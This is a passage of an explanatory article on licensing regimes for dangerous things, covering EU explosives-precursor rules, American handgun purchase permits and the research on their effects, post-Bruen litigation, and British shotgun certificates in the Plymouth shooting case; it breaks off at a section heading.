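# Licensing and permit regimes for dangerous means, from firearms to frontier AI

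## How licensing works between a ban and free possession

Licensing is a legal method for controlling things that are useful in most hands and dangerous in some. The law forbids anyone to hold, make or use the thing without a license, or permit, which an authority grants in advance and on conditions to named people or organizations. Governments license firearms, radioactive materials and dangerous pathogens this way, and bills in the United States would extend the method to companies that train the most capable AI models.

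A scheme's official name is a poor guide to what it does. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American federal agencies act, counts certificates, approvals, registrations and charters as licenses. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, the law professors Biber and Ruhl (2014) tried to develop a theory of the permit power, which legal scholars had largely ignored. In a shorter version under the same title, they define a permit as an agency's discretionary permission to do what a statute would otherwise forbid, granted under that statute and subject to review in court (Biber and Ruhl 2016). A "registration" that requires prior approval, such as the American one for dangerous pathogens, is a license by that definition.

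### The range of options

Lawmakers can leave a dangerous thing unregulated and let the courts deal with any harm, or they can ban it. Four other options lie between these two. They differ in what a person must do before possessing the thing, and in what officials must do if the holder is unsuitable.

| Option | What the would-be holder does first | What officials do about an unsuitable holder |
|---|---|---|
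| Free possession with liability | Nothing | Nothing in advance; courts act after harm |
| Notification | Tells the authority, then goes ahead | Spot the danger in the notice and step in |
| Registration (record only) | Enters a name on an official list | Find some other legal ground to act |
| General license | Meets published conditions | Take the permission away from that holder |
| Specific license | Applies and waits for a decision | Refuse the application |
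| Ban | Has no lawful route | Enforce the ban |

The largest difference in the table is between general and specific licenses. Biber and Ruhl explain that an activity under a general license is lawful until the agency withdraws approval, while one under a specific license is unlawful until the agency grants approval. If the agency is understaffed or slow, people can therefore go ahead under a general license but must wait under a specific one.

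The neighboring options overlap. Some general licenses require only a notice of intent, after which the holder may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it, so they are effectively notification systems. A general license that requires no notice looks much like free possession, except that the agency can bring a particular holder back under its control, which it cannot do when a statute exempts the activity. To use that power, the agency has to know that the holder exists, and a license without notice gives it no list of holders.

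The table leaves out an informal arrangement, in which a legislature bans something broadly and lets officials prosecute only the cases that worry them. Biber and Ruhl acknowledge that this makes serious offenders easier to convict, because prosecutors can charge a small violation they can prove instead of a large one that is hard to prove. But everyone else who violates the ban can't be sure whether they will be prosecuted.

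### Ban or license: the European rules on explosives precursors

Bans and licenses are alternative ways to control the same object, and European law on explosives precursors treats them that way. Precursors are chemicals with everyday uses that people can also misuse to make explosives. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists the attacks in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017 among those in which terrorists used homemade explosives.

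The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bans members of the general public, meaning anyone acting outside a trade, business or profession, from acquiring, importing, possessing or using certain listed chemicals above a set concentration. Each member state may keep that ban in full or license private buyers to obtain some of the chemicals up to a second, higher concentration. No state may license the public above the higher limit. The European Union's reason, given in the regulation's preamble, is that the risk at that strength outweighs the negligible legitimate use, because weaker products or substitutes do the same job.

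So a single chemical can be sold freely to the public at low strength, banned or licensed at medium strength depending on the country, and banned at high strength. The regulation also contains something close to a general license for professional users. They need no license, but they must be able to show that they need the chemical for their work, and the seller asks for proof of identity, the nature of the business and the intended use. The seller need not ask again for a year if the purchases stay much the same.

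According to the European Commission's list of November 2025, sixteen member states have a prohibition, as does Norway, which applies the regulation from outside the union. Eight license private buyers: Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden. The list cites national laws for Austria, Germany and Spain without indicating whether they prohibit or license. Some of the licensing regimes are narrow, covering one substance in Portugal, three in Slovakia and four in Sweden.

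An earlier European law also let countries choose registration. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) said that the resulting differences between countries created important security gaps and made it hard for companies to trade across borders. The 2019 regulation therefore allows licensing as the only exception to the ban. Attacks of this kind are so rare that comparing eight countries with sixteen would show little about whether the licensing countries are less safe than the others. The present rules may soon change. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2025), an internal security strategy, promised a proposal in 2026 to revise them, and the Commission's counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026 described its review as still under way.

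### Four steps, and who has to prove what

A licensing regime works in four steps: screening, conditions, inspection and withdrawal. The burden of proof shifts between steps, and the European regulation is explicit enough to show who bears it at each one.

Screening is the authority's check on an applicant before it gives permission. In the European Union, an applicant must show a need for the chemical and a legitimate use for it. The authority also considers whether a weaker product would work, whether the applicant has criminal convictions anywhere in the EU, and how they plan to store the chemical. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate, so doubt counts against the applicant, unlike in a criminal trial.

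Laws differ widely in how much of this decision they leave to the official. Under a "must issue" rule ("shall issue" in American gun laws), the official has to license anyone who meets a closed list of criteria, such as age, training and criminal record. Once the applicant proves the listed facts, the state can refuse only if it finds a disqualifying one. Under a discretionary rule ("may issue" in American gun laws), the official can turn away someone who meets every listed criterion, so the applicant also has to persuade the official. A must-issue rule guards against favoritism and prejudice, but it keeps officials from acting on a warning sign that legislators didn't list. The European regulation is closer to a discretionary rule, because it requires the authority to weigh all relevant circumstances. It also names a ground on which the authority must refuse a license, but none on which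 it must grant one. National rules can narrow this discretion, and applicants can appeal a refusal.

License conditions are the duties that come with a license, such as secure storage, record-keeping or a limit on quantity. A European precursor license names the chemicals it covers, may allow one purchase or several, and lasts three years at most. At every sale, the seller must check the buyer's identity and license and write the amount sold on the license. While the license is valid, the holder must show, if the authority asks, that the conditions for granting it are still met.

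At inspection, the regulator has to look for evidence of a breach, and unless it finds some, the holder can continue. Record-keeping duties shift some of this work to the people being inspected. European sellers must keep their transaction records for 18 months and be able to show inspectors that their sales staff know which products the rules cover. The regulation specifies much less about private buyers. The authority considers the storage a buyer proposes, but nothing in the licensing article requires anyone to visit and check it.

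The authority has to justify withdrawing a license. It may suspend or revoke one if it has reasonable grounds for believing that the holder no longer meets the conditions, and the holder can appeal. The authority must refuse a new applicant if it doubts their purpose, but doubt is not enough to withdraw an existing license, and even with reasonable grounds the authority may choose not to act. The same troubling fact could therefore keep an applicant out and leave a holder in place. Licenses expire partly to close that gap, since a holder whose license runs out must apply and make the case again.

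### Why check before any harm

Licensing is expensive, and most applicants are harmless. The standard argument for bearing the expense comes from the economist Steven Shavell, who asked when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should regulate beforehand. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the answer depends on four things: whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

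The first two concern the strength of the threat of a lawsuit. Liability works by making people count the harm they might do to others as a cost of their own. Suppose an accident would do $10 million of damage, the holder owns $200,000, and victims would manage to trace and sue the holder half the time. The holder's expected payment after an accident is then $100,000, or one percent of the harm. A $5,000 precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to society, but it saves the holder only $1,000, so a holder who weighs only their own costs will not buy it. The threat weakens as the possible harm grows relative to the holder's wealth, and it is especially weak for dangerous pathogens and strong radioactive sources.

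Differences in knowledge can favor either liability or licensing. A company usually understands its own plant better than an official does, which favors letting it choose its precautions and holding it liable for mistakes. An authority may know things that a holder does not, such as how a pathogen spreads, which favors licensing. With deliberate misuse, the knowledge is split between the applicant, who knows what he intends, and the police, who know what he has done before. Liability tends to cost less to run, because courts act only after harm, while a licensing office processes everyone.

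Shavell (1984) found in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* that regulation also misses the right level of care, because the regulator lacks perfect information about the risks. Neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better, and using both is generally best. A license therefore need not protect its holder from being sued.

Shavell's framework is about accidents and has to be extended somewhat to cover people who intend to kill. Criminal punishment partly makes up for the weakness of lawsuits because it can deter people who have no assets to lose, but it does little to deter an attacker who expects to die. Any effective control on such an attacker has to work before the attack.

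The argument also supports safety regulation in general, not licensing in particular. A government can regulate safety without requiring permission, by publishing standards and fining those who break them. Licensing adds a record of who holds what, a chance to refuse applicants, and a sanction (loss of the license) that does not depend on proving a crime. Biber and Ruhl make the related point that an agency can use permits to identify who might be breaking the law, where, and which standard applies.

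Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that checking in advance can even encourage useful activity. Courts make mistakes, so a careful firm may still lose a lawsuit, and fear of this keeps some firms that would benefit everyone out of business. Such a firm can go ahead if a regulator first examines it and sets it a standard, and complying reduces or removes its liability. The theory applies where society gains more from the activity than the firm does. It also needs a competent regulator, because regulators misjudge firms too, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume in an earlier version.

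### Choosing between general and specific licenses

Lawmakers who choose licensing must also decide how closely to examine each applicant. Biber and Ruhl base this choice on how much harm the activity could do and how much it varies from case to case. If both are low, an agency can study the activity once, set conditions by rule and let everyone who meets them proceed. It should examine each applicant if both are high. Mixed cases call for something in between, such as a general license with a notice and a few extra conditions. But if an agency adds enough case-by-case review, a court may treat its decision as an individual order and require the procedures that apply to one.

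For the most dangerous means, this points to specific licenses, because the possible harm is high and the risk varies mostly with the holder. Two identical rifles pose very different risks in different homes. Biber and Ruhl list reasons for relaxing the default, including heavy burdens on small businesses, little need for new information, and political resistance. They warn against relying on just one of these reasons, especially political resistance.

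The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in the 1990s that permits reverse the proper order by making citizens ask permission for what they should be free to do, and he called the practice a racket. Biber and Ruhl concede that the permit power is vast and easily abused, but they consider his account a caricature. Much of their answer is to use general licenses, which give permission in advance to everyone who qualifies and so leave officials less to bargain with.

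Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), replying from experience in *General Permits*, accept the theory but object that agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers often abuse general permits in practice. Biber and Ruhl themselves report that the Corps, which licenses the filling of wetlands, has sometimes given surface coal mines permits after the fact. Officials may be tempted to ask too much of applicants for specific licenses and can easily ask almost nothing under general ones.

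### Two errors, delay and the advantage of incumbents

Screening can admit a dangerous applicant or refuse a safe one. With the same information, a stricter standard reduces the first error but increases the second, and only better information reduces both. When dangerous applicants are very rare, most of the people flagged by even an accurate test will be safe. If a licensed holder commits a massacre, investigators reconstruct every decision in the file. A farmer or researcher who is wrongly refused can appeal, but the public never hears about the work they could not do. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have reason to refuse too often, unless the law requires them to license anyone who qualifies or a court reviews their refusals.

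Delay affects safe and dangerous applicants alike. The European regulation caps the application fee at the cost of processing and gives the authorities of other member states ten working days to answer a request for criminal records, but its licensing article sets no deadline for the decision itself. A wait of some months may be only a nuisance in a slow-moving field, but it can take up most of a product's useful life when the technology changes quickly.

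Established holders bear these costs most easily. Biber and Ruhl observe that much of the expense of a permit is fixed, because learning which permits to seek and how to fill in the forms costs a small applicant about as much as a large one. Renewal is cheaper than a first application, since the holder has already gathered most of the information. They cite research by Thomas Dean and Robert Brown, who found that firms were larger, on average, in industrial areas with heavier regulation. This correlation may arise partly because large plants attract more regulation, and not only because they are better able to survive it.

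The more serious worry is that the regulator comes to serve the firms it licenses. Its officials meet those firms often, depend on them for technical knowledge, and may later recruit from them or work for them. The firms benefit from conditions that they already meet and a newcomer does not. Officials with discretion can favor them by keeping a rival waiting without stating a ground for refusal. A closed list of criteria makes this favoritism harder, although incumbents can still lobby over what goes on the list.

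## Handgun purchase permits in Connecticut, Missouri and other American states

Attacks with homemade explosives are too rare to show whether licensing prevents them, but gun deaths in the United States are common enough to measure the effect of licensing. In 2021, 48,830 Americans died of firearm injuries, about 54 percent of them by suicide and 43 percent by homicide, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Federal law does not require a license to buy a gun, so each state decides whether to require one. Since the 1990s, some states have introduced purchase permits and others have repealed them, and researchers have used these changes to estimate how permits affect the death rate.

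### What the buyer has to do

A permit-to-purchase law sends the buyer to the police before the shop. Going by the outline in County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* and the rules of individual states, the fullest versions work like this:

1. The buyer applies to a state or local police agency, in some states in person.
2. The agency takes fingerprints, which tie the application to one body and make a borrowed identity hard to use.
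3. Officials search criminal and other records, and can take days or weeks over it.
4. The buyer takes a safety course or passes a test.
5. The agency grants or refuses the permit. The buyer cannot get a gun in the meantime, so the processing time works as a waiting period even where the law does not set one.
6. The buyer shows the permit to the seller. Some laws require a second records check at this point.
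7. The permit expires, and anyone who wants another gun after that must apply again.

Many states require only some of these steps, and how long a permit lasts varies widely. Under the Oregon measure described in OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds most of Measure 114 gun law* (2026), a permit would last up to five years. A Hawaii permit gives the buyer 30 days to acquire a handgun, up from 10.

A purchase permit covers only the purchase of a gun. When it expires, the holder cannot buy another gun but keeps those already bought, and revoking it does not by itself recover them. Screening also applies only to the buyer, not to others in the home. In October 2026 a teenager used a shotgun his mother had bought to kill three students and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon.

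In a state without a permit law, a person buying a gun from a licensed dealer goes through an instant background check. The dealer sends the buyer's application to the FBI electronically or by phone, and the answer usually comes within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Critics call this the Charleston loophole, after the 2015 murder of nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The killer used a pistol that a dealer had sold him while his check was still open. An unfinished check can therefore end in a sale, much as under a notification system, whereas under a permit law the buyer cannot get the gun until the check is finished.

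Federal law also does not require background checks for sales between private individuals. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have closed most of that gap for handguns, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. Researchers use the term "comprehensive background check" for a check that also covers private sales. Some states require these checks but not a permit. They are a useful comparison because they check buyers' records for nearly all sales without requiring buyers to go to the police first.

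### Building a stand-in state

The synthetic control method estimates what Missouri's death rate would have been if the state had kept its permit. Researchers take a weighted average of states that did not change their laws, choosing the weights so that the average resembles Missouri as closely as possible before the repeal, and then compare the two afterward. Comparing Missouri only with itself before the repeal would mix the effect of the repeal with national trends, and comparing it with a single neighbor would make the result depend on that neighbor.

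If *Y* is Missouri's death rate in some year after the repeal and *Y*ⱼ is the rate in comparison state *j*, the estimated effect is *Y* − Σ*w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ. The weights *w*ⱼ are never negative and add up to one. Suppose that a mix of 60 percent state A and 40 percent state B closely matched Missouri's rate until the repeal. If A then has 5 gun homicides per 100,000 people and B has 7.5, the synthetic Missouri has 6. If the real Missouri has 7.5, the estimate is an increase of 25 percent. The percentages in these studies all compare a state with its synthetic version, not with its own past.

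To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison state as if it had changed its law. A real effect should produce a larger gap than nearly all of these comparisons. The test is weak when there are few comparison states. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws*, a study of suicide among adolescents and young adults, used 13. If the repeal had no effect, Missouri would have had a one in 14 chance, or about 7 percent, of showing the largest gap, so even that result would not meet the usual 5 percent standard.

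The stand-in can also fit badly. In the same study, young adults' firearm suicide rate was higher in Missouri than in synthetic Missouri from 1999 to 2002. In Missouri, their rate of suicide by other means diverged from the stand-in's in 2006, the year before the repeal. Even if the fit is perfect before the law changes, the estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else affecting deaths happens afterward in that state alone, which the method provides no way to check.

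### Four states, 1985 to 2017

McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues applied the method to four states in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (2020). Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri repealed its requirement in 2007. Maryland and Pennsylvania introduced comprehensive background checks at the point of sale but did not require a permit.

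Connecticut's firearm homicide rate after the law was 27.8 percent lower than its stand-in's, and its firearm suicide rate was 23.2 to 40.5 percent lower. After Missouri's repeal, firearm homicide was 47.3 percent higher and firearm suicide 23.5 percent higher. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent relationship between death rates and the checks in Maryland and Pennsylvania. The opposite changes in Connecticut and Missouri are the best evidence for permits, because few other explanations would account for both a fall after one state adopts the law and a rise after another repeals it.

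The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their directions. Two earlier analyses, both from 2015, used the same method on shorter periods. One, reviewed in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, estimated the effect of Connecticut's law on homicide using 39 comparison states and data from 1984 to 2005. The other, *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri*, covered suicide from 1981 to 2012.

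| Outcome | Estimate published in 2015 | McCourt and colleagues, data to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm homicide, Connecticut | −40% (data to 2005) | −27.8% |
| Firearm suicide, Connecticut | −15.4% (data to 2012) | −23.2% to −40.5% |
| Firearm suicide, Missouri | +16.1% (data to 2012) | +23.5% |

With more years of data, the estimate for homicide in Connecticut shrank by almost a third, while the estimates for suicide grew. The results also depend on the method. As a check, the 2015 analysis of homicide used a simpler before-and-after comparison with other states, which showed a smaller fall in Connecticut. A longer period reduces the influence of unusual years, but it also requires that a mix of states that resembled Connecticut before 1995 still be a good comparison two decades later.

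Missouri's homicide estimate should be adjusted downward. McCourt and colleagues also found that killings without a gun rose by 18.1 percent relative to the stand-in, and a law about buying handguns should have had little effect on those. Something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it raised killings with and without guns in the same proportion, the rise specific to guns is about 25 percent (1.473 divided by 1.181), roughly half the original estimate. This correction is rough, but 25 percent would still be a large effect.

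### Younger victims and intimate partners

Two studies from 2025 extend this research to narrower groups of victims and to two more states. Maryland added a permit requirement to its existing checks in 2013, and Michigan repealed part of its permit law. Both studies use data from 1990 to 2019 and augmented synthetic control, which corrects statistically for any mismatch that remains between a state and its stand-in before the law changes.

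In *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths*, Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied people aged 15 to 24. In Connecticut, firearm homicide and suicide fell in the whole group and in most of the narrower age bands. After Missouri repealed its law, firearm suicide rose in every age band, but the homicide results were less consistent. Kennedy and colleagues describe the harm in Missouri as consistent and the results in Maryland and Michigan as mixed. They attribute the differences to the states' laws and their social and political settings. Many of these young people could not legally have bought a handgun from a dealer, since federal law set the minimum age at 21 throughout the period. If the permit protected them, it must have done so mostly by reducing the number of guns they got through other people.

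The evidence that permit laws prevent killings by a spouse or partner comes almost entirely from Missouri. Oliphant, Crifasi and colleagues (2025), in *Association of firearm purchaser licensing laws with intimate partner homicide*, estimated that the state's repeal raised such killings with a gun by 27.6 percent and all such killings by 21.0 percent. Gun killings rose among Black victims but did not change significantly among white victims. Gun killings of partners also did not change significantly after Michigan's partial repeal or after Connecticut and Maryland adopted permits. Such killings are few in any one state, so a moderate effect could go undetected. Still, if permit laws reliably prevented them, some effect should have appeared in Connecticut, where the other estimates are strongest.

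### Weak points in the inference

Nearly everything above is based on two changes in law, Connecticut's and Missouri's. When researchers added Maryland and Michigan, the pattern became less clear. This may be because the changes in those two states were smaller, since Michigan repealed only part of its law and Maryland already had comprehensive checks. Or Connecticut and Missouri may have been unusual.

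Other events coincided with these permit laws. In 1999 Connecticut passed a law that let police seize guns from dangerous people, and *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* lists a study by Gius that linked that law to a fall in homicide. An estimate of the permit law's effect after 1995 may therefore include some of the seizure law's effect. Maryland's 2013 act also banned many semi-automatic rifles and larger magazines. In Missouri, homicides in St. Louis rose steeply after 2013, and in 2016 legislators ended the permit requirement for carrying a concealed gun and the duty to retreat before using deadly force in public. The 2016 changes can have affected only the last year or so of McCourt and colleagues' data, but the rise in St. Louis homicides affected several years of it.

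The studies also share authors. McCourt and Crifasi co-wrote the 2020 study and both 2025 studies, and Webster co-wrote two of the three. The same people have made the same judgments about which states to compare and which years to include, so the three papers are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

Researchers outside the group have reached similar conclusions by comparing states. *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compared 48 states and found lower firearm homicide rates where the law required permits, but not where it required only universal background checks. In April 2026, Maple Goh and colleagues published a study of six kinds of state law and suicide from 1981 to 2024, which Psychiatric News summarized in *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. The study found that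 firearm suicide rates were 7 percent lower in states with handgun permits, after adjusting for demographic, economic and criminological differences.

States with permits tend to differ from other states in how many people own guns, so researchers who compare them may attribute to the permit an effect of low gun ownership. RAND (2026), a research organization that spent ten years reviewing studies of gun laws, reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between states. But a permit that discourages people from buying guns would itself lower ownership, so adjusting for ownership would remove part of the permit's effect.

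### RAND's grades

RAND's review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, grades the evidence for each effect of each type of law on a scale that runs from inconclusive through limited and moderate to supportive. The fifth and last scheduled edition came out in January 2026 and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND said the new edition increased confidence that purchase permits may reduce both total homicides and gun homicides. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the grade for this evidence is only "limited".

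The evidence on permits and mass shootings is also graded limited, after being inconclusive or missing until the 2024 edition, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. Any effect is hard to detect because mass shootings are so infrequent. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) also graded the evidence on permits and adult suicide as limited.

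The review covers studies published through 2024, so it omits the work on young people and intimate partners, as well as Goh and colleagues' study. It also grades the evidence for some background checks higher than the evidence for permits. RAND finds moderate evidence that checks by dealers reduce firearm homicides and that extending them to private sales reduces total homicides. These findings fit poorly with the results for Maryland and Pennsylvania and with Siegel's. However, RAND is grading the quality of the evidence, not the size of the effect. More states have changed their rules on background checks than on permits, so researchers have had more cases to study.

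*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) found that the estimated effects of individual gun laws were often small and uncertain. That alone is reason for some suspicion of a 47 percent estimate for a single law.

Gun-rights writers object to RAND's review itself. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, argues that its conclusions were predictable because Arnold Ventures, the foundation of Laura and John Arnold, whom he calls anti-gun, has paid for the project since 2018. RAND names Arnold Ventures as the funder and describes the work as objective and evidence-based. The funding is a good reason to read the review carefully, but it is not evidence of an error in the studies of permits. RAND also gave permits the lowest grade above inconclusive, which a reviewer determined to promote them would probably not have done.

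### Which step might prevent deaths

States adopt or repeal all the parts of a permit law together, so the studies of Connecticut and Missouri cannot separate the effect of the visit to the police from the effects of the fingerprinting, the training or the delay. Comparisons with other laws give some clues.

Background checks alone do not seem to be enough. Maryland and Pennsylvania checked private buyers as well as dealers' customers, with no consistent effect. A permit adds contact with the police, and a straw buyer (someone who buys a gun for a person legally barred from having one) may be willing to fill in a form at a shop but not to give fingerprints at a police station. A permit also gives private sellers a simple document to ask for. But RAND stresses that gun laws work only as well as officials enforce them, and checks alone may have failed in the two states because private sellers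 often skipped them.

Permit laws may well prevent suicides by delaying purchases. *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* notes that suicidal thoughts are often transient, so a person who cannot get a gun this week may no longer be suicidal next week. RAND finds moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and total homicides. In Goh and colleagues' study, waiting periods were associated with a 13 percent lower rate of firearm suicide, nearly twice the difference for permits. States with waiting periods, purchase permits and concealed-carry licenses had a rate 25 percent lower than states with none of them.

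If permits prevent suicides mainly by delaying purchases, a state could get much of the same protection by making every buyer wait, without licensing anyone. A waiting period would also delay people who already hold a five-year permit, who may otherwise be able to buy another gun immediately. But it would not identify buyers with violent records, and permits seem to stand out for their estimated effect on homicide.

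There is little evidence on the effects of training requirements. A safety course might reduce accidents or careless storage, or it might reduce deaths simply by discouraging some people from buying a gun. The second effect would burden every harmless buyer who was discouraged.

### The limit on discretion after *Bruen*

The Constitution now restricts officials' freedom to go beyond a records check and use their own judgment, for example by refusing an applicant who has no conviction but whose behavior worries them. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that applicants for a license to carry a handgun in public show "proper cause", meaning a need for self-defense beyond that of ordinary people. The Court also set a general test for gun laws. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what a person wants to do,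 the government must show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms.

In footnote 9 of the opinion, the Court said it was not condemning the "shall issue" systems of 43 states, in which a general wish for self-defense is reason enough for a permit. It observed that these states use background checks and safety courses to confirm that applicants are law-abiding, and that their officials apply narrow, objective and definite standards. But it left room to challenge a system put toward "abusive ends", such as one with long waits or high fees.

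A state can therefore check an applicant against a closed list of criteria but cannot demand a special reason for wanting a gun. This is nearly the reverse of the European rule on explosives precursors, which does demand one. Under the same footnote, a long enough delay could make a permit system unconstitutional, even though delay is one of the steps most likely to prevent deaths.

*Bruen* concerned permits to carry guns, not permits to buy them, and judges disagree over how far its footnote on carry permits settles cases about purchase permits. In March 2026, the footnote divided an eleven-judge panel considering California's background checks for ammunition, as Bloomberg Law's *California's Ammo Background Check Law Divides Appeals Court* (2026) reports.

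The clearest ruling so far on permits to buy concerns two Hawaii rules. One gives buyers 30 days to use a handgun permit, and the other requires them to bring a newly acquired gun to a police station for inspection within five days. In *Yukutake v. Lopez* (2025), a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the challengers. A larger panel reversed that decision in September 2026. *Ninth Circuit Reverses Course, Upholds Hawaii's Bizarre Gun Purchasing Restrictions* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The majority treated both rules as parts of a shall-issue system, presumed them constitutional, and left the challengers to prove abuse. It considered the burdens modest and procedural.

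Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, relays an objection from Kostas Moros of the Second Amendment Foundation. Moros argues that *Bruen* put the burden of justification on the government, and that the court used one footnote to shift it to the citizen. Critics also rely on a June 2026 Supreme Court decision against another Hawaii law, which barred people from carrying guns onto private property open to the public without the owner's permission. NPR's *Supreme Court bars 'vampire rules' on gun ownership* (2026) reports a 6 to 3 vote. That law concerned the consent of property owners, not a police permit, so the decision does not settle the matter.

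Whether permit laws survive court challenges depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the challengers bear it, they must show that a state's waits or fees effectively deny guns to ordinary citizens, and most permit laws will survive. If the state bears it, it must find early American laws that resemble a modern purchase permit, but fingerprinting and computerized records have no close counterpart in the eighteenth century.

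### Oregon, Washington and Minnesota in late 2026

Oregon voters approved Measure 114, which includes a purchase permit, with 50.6 percent of the vote in November 2022, but lawsuits have kept it from taking effect since. A federal judge ruled in 2023 that the measure did not violate the US Constitution. On December 3, 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court upheld most of it under the state constitution by six votes to one (McNamara, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court Upholds Most of Measure 114 Gun Law*).

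The court upheld the permit and both records checks, one before the permit and another at the sale. It also upheld a rule that stops a sale from going ahead by default when the state police have not finished a check. But it struck down the requirements to take a class and to demonstrate safe handling to an examiner. Nobody could lawfully acquire a gun without meeting these requirements, and the measure set no objective standard for either, so an applicant's right would have depended on an examiner's opinion. Legislators may still write such a standard. McNamara notes that opponents can also still challenge the law in federal court or contest particular applications of it.

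Washington State's permit law, House Bill 1163, starts in 2027. The state announced the fees in September 2026, and Knighton (2026), in *Washington State Announces Cost for Privilege of Buying A Gun*, attacks them as costly, the kind of objection that *Bruen*'s footnote allows. Washington also requires safety training. If Oregon starts issuing permits without a training requirement, researchers will be able to compare two neighboring states whose new permits differ in this respect, but they will need years of data on deaths.

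The federal government joined the challengers in September 2026, when it sued Minnesota and its two largest cities over the state's permit requirement for handguns and certain rifles. According to CBS News' *Federal government sues Minnesota over firearm permit laws, citing Second Amendment*, the government claims that the system violates the rights of residents who do not have a permit to carry. The Supreme Court may soon say more about its general test. In the first week of December it heard arguments on whether local governments may ban semi-automatic weapons like the AR-15.

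Oregon's permit cannot start before January 2028, which will give buyers more than five years' warning. In November 2022, the month of the vote, the state had 153 percent more firearm background checks than a year earlier, according to OPB. People who buy guns before the permit begins can keep them without going through the new screening.

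## Withdrawing gun licenses before the Plymouth and Aurora shootings

A purchase permit gives the police no control over a gun after the sale, but Britain and Illinois license possession, so a person who loses the license can no longer lawfully keep the gun. Police in Plymouth, England, took Jake Davison's shotgun and certificate in December 2020 but returned both seven months later, five weeks before he killed five people. The Illinois State Police revoked Gary Martin's firearm owner's identification card in 2014, but nobody collected his handgun, and he killed five people with it in Aurora in February 2019.

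### British certificates

Almost anyone in England and Wales who wants a gun needs a certificate from the local police force. A shotgun certificate covers most shotguns, and a firearm certificate covers rifles and other more tightly controlled guns. Both last five years.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, set out the test for shotgun certificates in *Operation Begna*, its investigation of the Plymouth case. Under the Firearms Act 1968, the police must issue a certificate if the applicant has served no disqualifying prison sentence, has a referee of good character, has a good reason for wanting a shotgun, and would not endanger "public safety or the peace". The last condition requires the police to predict what the applicant might do, so they can refuse someone with no convictions if they think the danger is real.

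The police can revoke a certificate on similar grounds, and the holder can appeal to the Crown Court. The Plymouth coroner was concerned that judges who hear these appeals lack training, according to *Wide-ranging Prevention of Future Death Reports issued following the Plymouth Shootings Inquests*, a summary by the barristers' chambers 3PB.

On March 31, 2026, 470,785 people held at least one certificate, the fewest since comparable figures began in 2016, according to *New FAC SGC statistics*, a forum post that reproduces part of the Home Office's June 2026 bulletin. The table combines certificate totals from *Home Office figures show need for firearms licensing reform*, by the British Association for Shooting and Conservation (BASC), with decisions from the Home Office's *Firearm and shotgun certificates, April 2024 to March 2025* (2025).

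| Certificate | On issue, March 31, 2026 | New applications refused, year to March 2025 | Revoked, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | 140,257 | 334 (5%) | 542 |
| Shotgun | 457,340 | 1,073 (7%) | 1,476 |

Police therefore revoke about one certificate in 300 each year.

### How Davison got his shotgun

Davison applied in July 2017, when he was 18. He had no convictions, and he declared on the form that he was autistic. Police records showed that he had assaulted two teachers and a pupil while at school, and that someone had named him as a possible suspect in an assault in 2016.

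A firearms enquiry officer, the civilian or police employee who investigates applicants, telephoned Davison's referee, visited Davison's home, and spoke to his mother and uncle. The officer also wrote to Davison's doctor, who declined to give an opinion, saying that behavioral disorders were outside his expertise. Many doctors replied that way, and the licensing unit went ahead without the information. The officer rated the risk very low, and a supervisor approved the application. The force issued the certificate on January 22, 2018, and Davison bought a pump-action shotgun that March.

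Under the force's own scoring sheet, the school assaults made him high risk, so the unit had to refuse him or send the case to a senior manager. The Keyham Jury (2023), which heard the inquest into the shootings in that district of Plymouth, called the grant a serious failure. The IOPC was a little less critical of what happened in 2017, finding that national guidance was vague about when to seek more medical evidence and that there was little sign then that the adult Davison was an immediate threat.

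### Seven months without the gun

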